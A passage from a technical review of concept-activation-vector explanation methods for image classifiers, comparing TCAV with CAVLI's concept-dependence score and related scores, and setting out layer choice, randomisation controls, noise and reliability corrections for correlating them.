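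The class-level score is the mean ICS over the images, with a neutral value of 0. It can differ from TCAV because ICS depends on how much of the concept each image has. Suppose the average slope is 0.2. A photograph 2 units beyond the baseline towards "striped" has an ICS of 0.4, while one 1 unit short of the baseline has an ICS of −0.2. TCAV would count both as positive if their sensitivities were positive.

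Schrouff and colleagues tried several baselines, and whether ICS passes the reversal check depends on which one the analyst uses.

| Baseline | Definition of a′ | ICS when v is reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed image | Activations of a black, white, noisy or average image | Unchanged |
| Entropy-maximizing | Activations near the image's own that make the prediction as uncertain as possible | Unchanged |
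| Concept-occluding | The image's activations, moved along v to the linear classifier's boundary | Unchanged |
| Concept-forgetting | f(x) − λv, for a chosen step length λ > 0 | Usually changes sign |

With the first two baselines, v appears once in each factor of the formula, so replacing v with −v introduces two minus signs that cancel. The concept-occluding baseline depends on v, but "striped" and "not striped" share the same boundary, so a′ stays the same.

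Schrouff and colleagues also derived a formula that shows the cancellation. For the last layer of a two-class network with the entropy-maximizing baseline, ICS = cos²θ × (p − 0.5), where θ is the angle between v and the weights of that layer. If p is 0.9, cosines of 0.5 and −0.5 both give an ICS of 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10. In this setting, a concept's ICS cannot be negative on an image that the network assigns to the class, even if the concept's conceptual sensitivity is negative on every image.

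This is not necessarily a mistake. An outdoor photograph has little of the concept "indoor", which may have helped the classifier to answer "zebra". If so, the photograph's position between outdoor and indoor contributed positively, and ICS measures that contribution. TCAV measures the effect of moving the photograph towards "indoor", which is negative.

With the concept-forgetting baseline, the formula reduces to p_k(f(x)) − p_k(f(x) − λv), the drop in probability when the analyst removes some of the concept. Suppose the probability of "zebra" is 0.90, falls to 0.60 after a step away from "striped" and rises to 0.95 after a step towards it. The ICS is then 0.30 for "striped" and −0.05 for "not striped". The sign follows TCAV, but the size does not, because the probability has little room left to rise. Schrouff and colleagues warn that a small step length λ makes every score small, while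 a large one can make every direction seem relevant. They left tuning λ to future work.

### Visual-TCAV

De Santis and colleagues designed Visual-TCAV for convolutional networks. For each image, they combine their concept map with a measure of how much each activation contributed to the class.

1. They rescale the concept map, M, so that 0 is typical of random images and 1 is typical of the concept examples.
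2. They average the CAV over positions to get one weight, q, per grid of activations. They set negative weights to zero and rescale the rest to lie between 0 and 1.
3. They use integrated gradients, starting from all-zero activations, to find how much each activation contributed to the class logit. If the network has more than two classes, they discard the negative contributions. They rescale the rest so that the total is at most 1, and call the results attributions.
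4. They multiply and add up:

Concept attribution = Σ over positions [M × Σ over grids (q × attribution)]

For example, suppose only the flank has a concept map value above zero, and that value is 1. If two grids have weights of 1 and 0.5 and attributions of 0.2 and 0.1 at the flank, the concept attribution is 1 × (0.2 + 0.05) = 0.25.

De Santis and colleagues compute the class-level score as the mean over many images, 200 in their experiments. *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, by Bianchi, Campi and colleagues, does the same with 100 images to score concepts for "cheeseburger". When a concept appears in only some of a class's images, De Santis and colleagues average only over the images that contain it, such as church interiors for "pews". A comparison with TCAV should therefore use the same selection of images for both scores.

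Visual-TCAV only partly passes the reversal check. Reversing v switches off the grids that had positive weights and switches on those that had negative ones, so the concept map highlights different places. "Striped" and "not striped" can therefore have different scores, which is an improvement on the CDS. But the two scores need not be opposites, and both could be high or both zero.

De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that, with more than two classes, their score cannot show that a concept counts against a class. If a concept's activations contribute 0.2 in one place and −0.5 in another, the score includes only the 0.2. A concept with a TCAV score near 0 can therefore have a positive mean attribution, and its rank among the concepts may differ from its rank under TCAV.

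## Choosing the layer and the output

Both the CDS and TCAV start from conceptual sensitivity, which depends on the layer where the analyst trains the CAV and on the output the analyst differentiates. Shukla and colleagues report using the penultimate layer, but the sensitivity of a logit there is the same for every image, so the CDS is undefined.

### When only a linear step remains

ResNet, Inception and DenseNet networks all end in a similar way. They average each grid of activations into a single number, then multiply these averages by weights and add a constant. If a is the list of averages, the logit for class k is

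h_k(a) = w_k · a + b_k

Aslam and colleagues prove that conceptual sensitivity is then constant. The gradient of h_k is w_k, whatever the value of a, so

CS(x) = ∇h_k(f(x)) · v = w_k · v

The right-hand side does not depend on the image x, so every image has the same sensitivity, w_k · v. The TCAV score is therefore 1 if w_k · v is positive and 0 otherwise.

Suppose there are two activations, the zebra weights are (2, −1), the constant is 0 and the CAV for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. A step of length 0.1 along the CAV raises the logit by 0.04 for two very different photographs:

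| | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | (3, 1) | (1, 4) |
| Zebra logit | 5 | −2 |
| Activations after the step | (3.06, 1.08) | (1.06, 4.08) |
| Zebra logit after the step | 5.04 | −1.96 |

The TCAV score is 1. If the analyst retrains the CAV with different random images and gets (0.28, 0.96), the sensitivity becomes 0.56 − 0.96 = −0.40 for both photographs, and the score drops to 0.

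Nicolson and colleagues had already noticed this behaviour and left such layers out of their experiments. They also left out the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, because the averaging that follows it is a linear operation. The behaviour depends on whether any nonlinear operation comes after the layer. Aslam and colleagues also tested RoBERTa, a language model with a nonlinear step inside its final classification stage, so they had to take the activations after that step for the theorem to apply.

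### What this means for the CAVLI test

Suppose Shukla and colleagues had used the zebra logit at the penultimate layer of ResNet-50. Every masked copy of a photograph would then have the same sensitivity, say 0.4. The first surrogate, which predicts sensitivity from the visible superpixels, would fit best with a constant term of 0.4 and every α weight equal to zero. The formula for γ would then divide zero by zero. Software might still print a meaningless number, because rounding errors can leave tiny nonzero weights and a correlation doesn't depend on their scale.

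The published tables contain ordinary values, so Shukla and colleagues must have done something else, which the paper does not describe. They may have used probabilities. They write the network as h_l(f_l(x)), where f_l gives "output logits" and h_l is an activation function. This notation would fit softmax, which turns logits into probabilities. They may instead have used the slope of the loss, the measure of error that guides training. Switching between these outputs is easy in practice. In InterpretDL, a library for explaining neural networks, the `gradient_of` setting selects the loss, the logits or the probabilities. They may also have used an earlier layer and called it penultimate, but it would have to come before the last convolutional block. Shukla repeats the words "penultimate layer" in the thesis without naming the output.

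Averaging can explain the TCAV columns. A single CAV gives a score of 0 or 1 at this layer, but the average over many CAVs can be a fraction, and Wenkmann and Garreau define the multi-run TCAV score as such an average. Aslam and colleagues, for example, trained a network to recognise blond hair in CelebA and tested the concept "necktie" on people who were not blond. At the last convolutional block of Inception V3, the mean TCAV score was 0.533 with a standard deviation of 0.507. Sixteen ones and 14 zeros would give those values, and Aslam and colleagues normally trained 30 CAVs per concept.

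If Shukla and colleagues averaged in this way and used logits for TCAV, GoogleNet's score of 0.78 for stripes would mean that about 78% of the CAVs, not 78% of the photographs, had a positive sensitivity. Likewise, the score of 0.12 for "indoor" would mean that most CAVs had a negative sensitivity for every zebra photograph.

### Probabilities with many classes

Using probabilities makes the sensitivity vary again, even at the penultimate layer. Let c_j = w_j · v be the constant sensitivity of the logit for class j. The slope of the probability p_k along the CAV is

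CS(x) = p_k × (c_k − Σ p_j c_j)

The sum is the average sensitivity across all classes, weighted by their probabilities for this image. The slope is positive if moving towards the concept raises the logit for class k faster than this average.

Suppose the logit sensitivities to "striped" are 0.5 for zebra, 0.8 for tiger and 0.1 for horse. Two photographs each have a zebra probability of 0.8, but the remaining 0.2 belongs to horse in one and tiger in the other.

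| Main rival | Weighted average | Sensitivity of the zebra probability | Sensitivity of the zebra logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0.42 | 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.42) = 0.064 | 0.5 |
| Tiger | 0.56 | 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.56) = −0.048 | 0.5 |

More stripes would raise the zebra logit in both photographs, but in the second they would raise the tiger logit even more. TCAV is therefore 1 with logits and 0.5 with probabilities, for the same network, layer, CAV and photographs. An analyst who computes the CDS from probabilities and TCAV from logits could find a disagreement that comes only from the choice of output.

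### Probabilities with two classes

With only two classes, using probabilities makes the CDS defined but nearly useless for comparing concepts. If the first class has probability p, the second has probability 1 − p, and the formula becomes

CS(x) = p × [c₁ − p c₁ − (1 − p) c₂] = p(1 − p) × c, where c = c₁ − c₂

The sensitivity depends on the concept only through the constant c, which is the same for every image and every masked copy. The factor p(1 − p) depends on the image.

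Now follow the CAVLI algorithm:

1. Fit a surrogate to p(1 − p) on the masked copies and call its weights δ. The α weights are c × δ, because multiplying the fitted values by a constant multiplies the weights by the same constant.
2. Let ρ be the correlation between the δ weights and the β weights. A correlation ignores the size of c but keeps its sign, so γ = ρ if c is positive and γ = −ρ if c is negative.
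3. Multiply γ by the sensitivity of the original image. The sign of c now appears twice and cancels:

CDS(x) = |c| × p(1 − p) × ρ

For example, take a photograph with p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, and three invented concepts for a smile classifier:

| Concept | c | CS | γ | CDS | TCAV from one CAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beard | 2 | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 1 |
| Glasses | −2 | −0.32 | −0.5 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Hat | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 1 |

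The CDS depends only on the size of c, and TCAV only on its sign. A concept and its reversal always have the same CDS, but here even two unrelated concepts, such as beard and glasses, have the same CDS if their values of c are the same size.

The sign of the CDS comes from ρ, which does not depend on the concept, so any one photograph has the same sign for every concept. Suppose showing the mouth raises the smile probability from 0.6 to 0.9. Then p(1 − p) falls from 0.24 to 0.09, so the mouth gets a positive β and a negative δ. If the probability instead rises from 0.1 to 0.4, p(1 − p) rises from 0.09 to 0.24, and both weights are positive. The sign therefore depends largely on whether the masked copies have probabilities below or above 0.5.

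This may affect the CelebA smile classifier, which has two classes. Shukla and colleagues mention the penultimate layer only for the ImageNet networks. If they also used it here, with probabilities as the output, |c| was the same for all four groups of faces. The four published averages would then differ only because of the classifier's probabilities and its response to masking, and a CAV for "hat" would have given averages in the same proportions.

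The ImageNet networks have 1,000 classes, so the concept does not reduce to a single constant there, and different concepts can have mean CDS values of different signs, as in the published tables.

### Agreement between layers

An analyst who wants to keep the logit as the output can use an earlier layer, where nonlinear steps make the sensitivity vary between images. But the TCAV score may change with the layer, and so may its agreement with the CDS.

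Aslam and colleagues measure how closely the TCAV scores at two layers agree. For any threshold between 0 and 1, the layers agree on a concept if both scores are above the threshold or neither is. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.6, the layers disagree only for thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9, so they agree over 70% of the range. The general formula for one concept is

agreement = 1 − |TCAV at one layer − TCAV at the other|

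They average this over concepts, so the result is one minus the mean absolute difference. They compared the penultimate layer with five earlier layers in each of three image classifiers, using four image collections, and ran a similar test on RoBERTa. In total they used 28 concepts and 50 combinations of class and concept. The ResNet-50 results below are listed from the latest layer to the earliest and use CAVs computed from differences between average activations.

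| Layer | Faces (CelebA) | Skin lesions | Synthetic shapes | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| layer4.2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.955 | 1.000 |
| layer4.1 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.906 | 0.662 |
| layer4.0 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.804 | 0.631 |
| layer3.5 | 1.000 | 0.903 | 0.783 | 0.352 |
| layer3.4 | 1.000 | 0.885 | 0.650 | 0.244 |

Aslam and colleagues conclude that agreement is mostly above 0.75 for the four layers before the penultimate one. Across the three image classifiers, 38 of the 48 values for those layers are above 0.75. They therefore recommend the penultimate layer as a fast substitute for the layers just before it.

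The first row only weakly supports that advice. Averaging is the only step between layer4.2 and the penultimate layer, so if both CAVs come from the same images, the two layers must give the same TCAV score with this type of CAV. The evidence about nonlinear steps starts at layer4.1.

The ImageNet column is the closest to the CAVLI test and the least reassuring. A layer that gave every concept a score of 0.5 would still have an agreement of at least 0.5 with any other layer. The values 0.352 and 0.244 are lower than that, so some scores must have been on opposite sides of 0.5. With CAVs from a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, the ImageNet value for layer4.2 was slightly lower, at 0.950, but the other four were higher, at 0.932, 0.795, 0.540 and 0.443. The ImageNet test used only the concept "stripes", on animals such as zebras, lions, leopards and tigers, so these averages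 come from few cases.

The agreement score can also be high when the conclusions differ. Scores of 0.55 and 0.45 have an agreement of 0.9, although one is above the nominal neutral point and the other is below it.

### Why layers can contradict each other

Nicolson and colleagues call CAVs at two layers consistent if adding one at the earlier layer always has the same effect as adding the other at the later layer. ReLU, the usual nonlinear step in image classifiers, rules this out because it replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the earlier CAV adds 1 to an activation. The output of ReLU rises by 1 if the activation was 2, by 0.6 if it was −0.4, and not at all if it was −3. No single direction at the later layer can match all three changes.

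They proved that consistent CAVs exist only if the function from one layer to the other is linear, or linear plus a term that is periodic in the direction of the earlier CAV. Trained networks are unlikely to meet this condition. In their experiments with "striped" in ResNet-50, even CAVs they optimised for consistency did not match exactly across layers, although ordinary CAVs for the concept matched better than random ones.

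TCAV scores for the same concept and class can contradict each other across layers. Nicolson and colleagues trained a small network on *Elements*, a synthetic collection of coloured and textured shapes. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next. The linear classifiers for shape concepts had over 93% accuracy at every layer tested, so poor CAV accuracy does not explain the reversal. In ResNet-50, stripes had a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" at layer4.1 but seemed to have no influence at earlier layers.

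To find out how common this is, they counted how many layers gave a TCAV score above the average for random CAVs. Their consistency score is 1 if all the layers are on the same side of that average and 0 if they split evenly. With eight layers, a split of six to two gives 0.5. The mean score was 0.868 for 96 class-concept combinations in ResNet-50 and 0.841 for 690 in the *Elements* network. The layers were therefore mostly on the same side, but 14% of the ResNet-50 combinations and 23% of the *Elements* ones scored 0.5 or less.

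Nicolson and colleagues suspect that CAVs at different layers capture different parts of a concept. When they generated images to match the CAVs for "car", the images showed box-like shapes for earlier layers and recognisable sections of cars for later ones. If they are right, disagreement between layers partly reflects how the network represents the concept, and averaging the layers would hide that. They recommend testing several layers.

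### Forcing the layers to agree

In *GCAV*, He, Sinha and colleagues (2025) try to remove the differences between layers. They train a CAV at each layer, compress them to the same length, then align and combine them into one global vector. They convert this vector back into a direction for each layer and compute TCAV scores as usual.

The scores did become much more even. For zebras in GoogleNet, these were the means and standard deviations across layers:

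| Concept | Mean before | Mean after | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dotted | 0.463 | 0.373 | 0.218 | 0.019 |
| Striped | 0.783 | 0.699 | 0.185 | 0.042 |
| Zigzagged | 0.647 | 0.503 | 0.232 | 0.027 |

However, the training procedure directly penalises variation in TCAV scores across layers, so a smaller standard deviation mainly shows that the training worked. A second penalty keeps the new directions close to the original CAVs. When He and colleagues removed it, the TCAV scores collapsed to about 0.5 at every layer, so the layers agreed but the scores carried no information about the concept. When they weighted the two penalties equally, instead of giving the variation penalty three times the weight, the standard deviation for "striped" fell only from 0.185 to 0.172.

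The original CAVs are the safer choice for a comparison with the CDS, because the global vector could make TCAV look stable across layers without making it more accurate at any of them.

### A rule for layers and outputs

A comparison of the CDS with TCAV should meet these conditions:

1. **Put a nonlinear step after the layer.** As a quick check, compute the logit's sensitivity for ten different images with one CAV. If all ten values are equal, move to an earlier layer.
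2. **Use the same output for both scores.** Kim and colleagues defined conceptual sensitivity with the logit, which makes it the natural default. If a two-class network has two logits, use the difference between them, because the probability depends only on that difference. Fit the β weights to the same output.
3. **Choose several layers before computing any scores.** For ResNet-50, layer4.1, layer4.0 and layer3.5 would be reasonable. Leave out concepts that the network does not represent well at a layer. Nicolson and colleagues focused on CAVs with at least 90% accuracy on new images.
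4. **Compare the scores separately at each layer.** The size of the CDS depends on the scale of the activations. If an engineer doubled all the activations at one layer and halved the weights that follow, the network would give the same answers and the same TCAV scores, but every CDS at that layer would be half as large. An average of raw CDS values over layers would therefore give some layers more weight for no good reason. If the CDS matches TCAV at only one of the layers, the claim of agreement should be limited to that layer.
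5. **Report the choices.** Readers need the exact name of the layer, whether the activations come from before or after its nonlinear step, the output, the number of CAVs and the spread of the TCAV scores across CAVs. The spread can expose a linear layer. If every CAV scores 0 or 1 and the mean is T, the standard deviation is about √(T(1 − T)), which for the published 0.78 would be 0.41.

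## Controls for shared ingredients and for noise

Even with a suitable layer and output, a correlation between the mean CDS and TCAV is hard to interpret because both scores depend on the conceptual sensitivity. The CDS is this sensitivity multiplied by the overlap coefficient γ, and TCAV is the fraction of images for which the sensitivity is positive. Both scores also normally use the same CAV. They could therefore correlate even if γ were meaningless. Noise can also hide real agreement.

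### How the formulas can produce a correlation

The table below shows five invented concepts. For each, the sensitivities of the zebra photographs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the mean determines the TCAV score. In the "constant γ" column, γ is 0.3 for all five concepts. In the "matching γ" column, γ is 0.3 for concepts with a positive mean sensitivity and −0.3 for concepts with a negative one.

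| Concept | Mean CS | TCAV | Mean CDS, constant γ | Mean CDS, matching γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | 0.16 | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.31 | −0.15 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With a constant γ, the mean CDS has a correlation of 0.999 with TCAV, even though a constant contains no information about regions of the image. If the sign of γ instead matches the direction of the concept's effect on the class, the correlation is zero. The signs could match in practice, because γ changes sign when the CAV does. The shared ingredient therefore builds in a positive correlation only if γ tends to be positive regardless of the direction of the concept's effect.

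### Removing the contribution of γ

The simplest control replaces γ with a positive constant. Rescaling by a positive constant doesn't change a correlation, so this is the same as correlating the plain mean of CS with TCAV. This control is also the most important comparison, because γ is what CAVLI adds to conceptual sensitivity.

If the mean CDS tracks TCAV no better than the mean CS does, the match with TCAV does not support the overlap step. If it tracks TCAV better, γ contributes something, but not necessarily information about regions. For example, if γ happened to be small on photographs with extreme sensitivities, it would damp the outliers and make the mean behave more like TCAV's count. If the mean CDS does worse, it may still contain information that TCAV lacks, but agreement with TCAV is no longer an argument for it. Shukla and colleagues do not report the mean CS, so their published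 tables do not allow this comparison.

The next control shuffles γ across the photographs of a class while leaving each photograph's CS in place. Averaged over many shuffles, the mean CDS becomes mean γ × mean CS, which removes the covariance between γ and CS. If the correlation with TCAV barely changes, the agreement does not depend on which photograph each γ came from, which is a problem for a score meant to describe individual photographs. If the correlation falls, pairing each γ with the CS of the same photograph helps the CDS match TCAV.

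Shuffling can also raise the correlation. If γ and CS are both positive on half the photographs and both negative on the other half, the mean CDS can be well above 0 while TCAV is a neutral 0.5. Shuffling moves the mean CDS closer to 0, so it agrees better with TCAV.

A variant swaps γ between concepts on the same photograph. If this makes no difference, γ probably depends on the photograph more than on the concept.

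### Training the CAVs on separate images

If the "striped" examples happen to include many animals, the CAV may point partly towards "animal". That could raise the sensitivity of the zebra logit, which would raise the TCAV score and, where γ is positive, the CDS. The two scores would then agree partly because both depend on the same skewed sample.

To measure this effect, split the concept images and the random images into two halves and train one CAV on each half. Then compute two correlations across concepts:

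- **Same half:** both scores use the CAVs from half 1.
- **Different halves:** the CDS uses the CAVs from half 1 and TCAV uses those from half 2.

Every CAV is trained on the same number of images, so a large gap between the same-half and different-half correlations points to shared error. If they are 0.8 and 0.5, for example, much of the apparent agreement came from that error. Comparing the different-half correlation with one from the full image sets would be unfair, because CAVs trained on fewer images are noisier.

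### Using random directions

Another control replaces the real concepts with meaningless ones. The analyst can train CAVs to separate two random sets of images, or keep the original training images and shuffle the labels "concept" and "not concept", which preserves any peculiarities of the images.

In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) used shuffled labels to test individual scores. Their p-value is the share of shuffled-label CAVs whose score is at least as far from neutral as the real concept's score. They tried texture concepts on GoogleNet's "great white shark" class, for which texture seemed unlikely to matter, and counted significant results as false positives. They also tested their own method, RCAV, which takes a step along the CAV and records the change in class probability.

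| Significance test | False positives, TCAV | False positives, RCAV |
|---|---|---|
| t-test | 100% | 93% |
| Comparison with uniformly random vectors | 80% | 40% |
| Comparison with shuffled-label CAVs | 60% | 13% |

These rates are not corrected for multiple testing. Pfau and colleagues explain that the t-test underestimates how much the scores of meaningless CAVs vary. They acknowledge that the network may use texture to recognise sharks, in which case some of the "false" positives would be true. Shuffling the labels still gives a stricter test of whether a TCAV score or a mean CDS differs from chance.

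Correlating the two scores across a few hundred meaningless CAVs gives an estimate of the built-in correlation. The estimate will often be strongly positive for the mean CS but should be close to zero for the CDS in any network. This is because the CDS is the same for a direction and its reversal, and a random CAV is equally likely to point either way if the two sets of images are the same size.

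A result near zero is therefore not reassuring about real concepts, because the analyst chose their directions. A more informative version uses |γ| × CS, which does change sign with the CAV. If meaningless directions give nearly as high a correlation as real concepts, the formulas explain most of the agreement.

### Randomising the network

The last control replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, trains new CAVs and recomputes both scores. A network with random weights has learned nothing about zebras, so if the two scores agree as well as before, their agreement is no evidence that either reflects what the trained network learned. Explanation methods carry this risk. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which heatmaps from randomised networks resembled those from trained ones.

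A low correlation is harder to interpret. Pfau and colleagues point out that CAVs are often less accurate in an untrained network, so the correlation may fall just because the CAVs are noisier. Randomising only the layers after the chosen one avoids this problem, because the activations and CAVs stay the same and only the network's use of the activations changes.

### Why a stable CAV can give an unstable TCAV score

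Each new sample of random images gives a slightly different CAV. Wenkmann and Garreau measured this variability by adding up the variances of the CAV's entries. They proved, under mild assumptions, that the total falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. They also trained 50 CAVs at each of several values of N between 10 and 300, and repeated this ten times. The 1/N pattern held approximately for images, tables, text and combinations of images and text.

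The variance of an image's conceptual sensitivity falls at the same rate, but the variance of the TCAV score often levels off. Suppose the sensitivity's standard error is 0.1 with 100 random images and 0.01 with 10,000. If the true sensitivity is 0.05, the estimate is positive about 69% of the time with 100 images and almost always with 10,000. If the true sensitivity is 0, the estimate is positive half the time with either number. TCAV counts an image as 1 if its sensitivity is positive and 0 otherwise, so adding random images doesn't make this image's contribution any less variable. Errors on different images may not cancel, because all the images share one CAV and many can change sign together.

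Wenkmann and Garreau kept the concept images fixed, which leaves out the noise from sampling them. Schnoor and colleagues derived the variance for CAVs that point from the average random activations to the average concept activations. Even with unlimited random images, this variance can't fall below a limit set by the variability of the concept images divided by their number. Concept images are often scarce. A typical concept in Broden, a widely used collection of labelled images, has about 50.

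### Multi-run TCAV and soft votes

The standard remedy is multi-run TCAV. The analyst divides the available images into s batches, trains a CAV on each and averages the scores:

T_multi = (T₁ + T₂ + … + T_s) ÷ s

If the runs are independent and equally variable, averaging s of them divides the variance by s. Wenkmann and Garreau found that splitting a fixed pool of 2,000 random images into more batches made the average TCAV score more stable. They recommend several runs of modest size for TCAV scores, but a single run with as many images as possible when the CAV itself must be stable. These recommendations conflict when TCAV is compared with the CDS, because the CDS depends on the size of the sensitivity as well as its sign. One option is to compute both scores in every run and average each across runs.

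Schnoor and colleagues object that splitting the images makes each CAV noisier, which pulls the average score towards 0.5. In their α-TCAV, a single CAV uses all the images, and each photograph casts a soft vote between 0 and 1:

α-TCAV = average of Φ(κ × CS(x) ÷ τ(x))

Here τ(x) is the standard error of the sensitivity for that photograph, meaning how much it would vary if the analyst retrained the CAV on new images. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 0.5, large positive numbers into nearly 1 and large negative numbers into nearly 0. The setting κ controls how sharp the vote is. (The α in the method's name has nothing to do with CAVLI's α weights.)

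With κ = 1 and τ = 0.1, sensitivities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.3 give votes of 0.54, 0.69 and 0.999, whereas ordinary TCAV would count all three as 1. The vote at κ = 1 is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, assuming Schnoor and colleagues' noise model and no prior reason to expect either sign. Setting κ = 1/√(s − 1) gives the same expected score as multi-run TCAV with s batches.

Their formulas give the following values for one photograph when the total number of images is fixed and s = 5:

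| Score | Standard deviation if the true sensitivity is 0 | Average score if the true sensitivity is 2τ |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV, one CAV | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| α-TCAV, κ = 1 | 0.29 | 0.92 |
| Multi-run TCAV, five CAVs | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| α-TCAV, κ = 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.81 |

The more stable scores are also closer to 0.5 when the concept has a real effect. The last two rows have the same average, but the soft vote has about a third less variance.

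Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on bird photographs, using ten attributes, ten species, three networks and 250 new CAVs per setting. They trained each CAV on 40, 160 or 400 images. Ordinary TCAV was always the most variable score, and the soft vote that matched multi-run TCAV was the least variable. Each soft vote gave nearly the same ranking of concepts as the score it most resembled, with rank correlations close to 1.

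A soft vote can also increase the built-in correlation. When κ is small, the vote is nearly linear in CS ÷ τ, so the class score behaves much like a mean sensitivity. Anyone who replaces TCAV with α-TCAV should therefore repeat the constant-γ control with the new score.

### Errors that more runs do not remove

Repeated runs reduce random error, but a CAV can also point consistently in the wrong direction. A linear classifier is trained to separate the two sets of images, and its weights may adjust to cancel unrelated variation in the activations. *Navigating Neural Space* illustrates this with a two-dimensional model that has class weights (1, −1) and a concept with true direction (1, 1). The model's sensitivity to the concept is 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0. If the classifier learns the direction (1, 0.8) instead, the sensitivity is 0.2 for every image and the TCAV score is 1. In the published example,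 the sign of the error depended on the direction of the unrelated variation.

A CAV based on the difference between average activations avoided the error in that example. The same paper compared the two kinds of CAV in an image classifier, using pairs of images with and without a known concept. The linear classifier separated the images better, but the difference of averages was closer to the true direction at all 13 convolutional layers and for all three image collections. High classifier accuracy therefore does not guarantee that the CAV points in the right direction.

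The method used to compute the CAV also affects noise. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that the standard deviation of TCAV scores across runs differed clearly depending on whether the CAVs came from average activations or from a support vector machine. An analyst should use the same type of CAV for both scores in the main comparison, then repeat the comparison with another type, because two scores that rely on the same wrong direction can agree perfectly and both be misleading.

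The source of the concept images can matter even more. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues trained two CAVs for each of 32 concepts in one scene classifier, one with images from ADE20k and one with images from Pascal. The CAVs recognised their concepts fairly well in both collections, but the average cosine similarity between the two CAVs for a concept was only about 0.08. For "rock" it was −0.02, so the two directions were almost perpendicular.

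Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences in the collections' contents are responsible. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images. The researchers recommend using images that resemble the network's training data. Repeating the comparison with a second collection tests for this problem. The separate-images control does not, because it splits one collection into halves that have the same peculiarities.

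### Randomness in LIME's masks

The CDS has a source of noise that TCAV and the mean CS lack, because γ depends on which superpixels the random masks hide. According to Wenkmann and Garreau, Garreau and Mardaoui traced LIME's instability to fitting the surrogate on too few masked copies. With enough copies, the weights settle on fixed values. One check is to compute γ twice with different random masks and increase the number of copies until the two values nearly match.

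CAVLI also fits both surrogates to the same copies. If a few copies happen to have unusually high zebra output and unusually high sensitivity, they can distort the α and β weights in the same way and inflate γ. Fitting the surrogates to separate sets of copies prevents this. The remaining errors are then independent and tend to pull γ towards zero.

### Reliability and the ceiling on a correlation

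Noise limits how strongly two scores can correlate, even if they measure exactly the same thing. The limit depends on each score's reliability, which is the share of its variance across concepts that comes from real differences and not from noise. To estimate it:

1. Divide the concept images, random images and class photographs into two separate halves.
2. Compute the mean CDS of every concept in each half, with new LIME masks.
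3. Correlate the two sets of values across concepts. The result estimates the reliability of the mean CDS.
4. Do the same for TCAV and for the mean CS.

Each half should be as large as the sets in the main comparison. Otherwise, the estimate applies to a noisier version of the score.

If the errors in two scores are independent, noise increases each score's variance but leaves their covariance unchanged on average. This gives

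observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

If the mean CDS has a reliability of 0.6 and TCAV has a reliability of 0.8, a perfect underlying match would produce a correlation of √0.48, or about 0.69. Charles Spearman's 1904 correction for attenuation estimates the underlying correlation by dividing the observed correlation by this value. An observed correlation of 0.55 becomes 0.55 ÷ √0.48, or about 0.79.

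The correction can reverse the main comparison. Suppose the mean CS has a correlation of 0.65 with TCAV and a reliability of 0.9, since it involves no masks. Its corrected correlation is 0.65 ÷ √(0.9 × 0.8), or about 0.77. The mean CS tracks TCAV better before the correction (0.65 against 0.55), but the mean CDS is slightly ahead after it (0.79 against 0.77). In this case, γ may add useful information that noise from the masks obscures, but the CDS as it stands still contains that noise.

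The correction is valid only if the errors are independent, so the observed correlation should come from CAVs trained on different halves. If both scores use the same CAV, the observed correlation could be 0.80 despite a ceiling of 0.69, and the corrected value would be 1.15, which is impossible for a correlation.

Averaging independent repetitions raises the ceiling. If one run has reliability R, the average of m runs has reliability mR ÷ (1 + (m − 1)R), by the Spearman–Brown formula. Averaging four runs would raise reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 to 0.86 and 0.94, and the ceiling would rise from 0.69 to 0.90.

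Reliability estimates from a handful of concepts are very uncertain. They also depend on which concepts the analyst includes, because a set of nearly neutral concepts has few real differences to detect. A reliable score can still be wrong, because a CAV that tilts towards "animal" in every run will give the same misleading result each time.

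## Correlating the two scores across concepts, models and layers

Shukla and colleagues planned to calculate "the mean correlation across all CDS scores", but they do not explain the phrase or report a coefficient. We can compute several coefficients from their 24 pairs of scores, and the result depends heavily on whether we compare across concepts or across networks.

### What counts as one observation

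Each observation is a pair of scores, the mean CDS and the TCAV score, for one combination of concept, class, model and layer. For example, stripes, zebra, ResNet-50 and layer4.1 together give one observation. Using more photographs or more CAVs makes the scores more precise but does not add observations.

A study with 40 concepts, three networks and three layers has 360 pairs of scores, but they are not independent, because each concept contributes nine of them. The same striped examples define the concept of stripes in every network, and the scores come from the same zebra photographs, so a skewed set of examples can distort the scores for stripes in all the networks. Aslam and colleagues found high agreement between late layers, which suggests that neighbouring layers of one network have even more in common.

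Suppose an analyst scores four concepts in one network and finds a correlation of 0.8 between the two scores. With four pairs, the usual 95% interval runs from −0.70 to nearly 1. Adding two exact copies of the network gives 12 pairs and the same correlation. The interval shrinks to between 0.42 and 0.94, even though the copies contain no new information. Real networks are not exact copies, so the true uncertainty lies between these extremes.

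*Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* applied a significance test to 18 classifiers trained on shuffled melanoma labels, and 13% of the results were positive and significant. The paper attributes this to the test treating each series of generated images as an independent observation, when it should have treated each classifier as one.

### The pooled correlation

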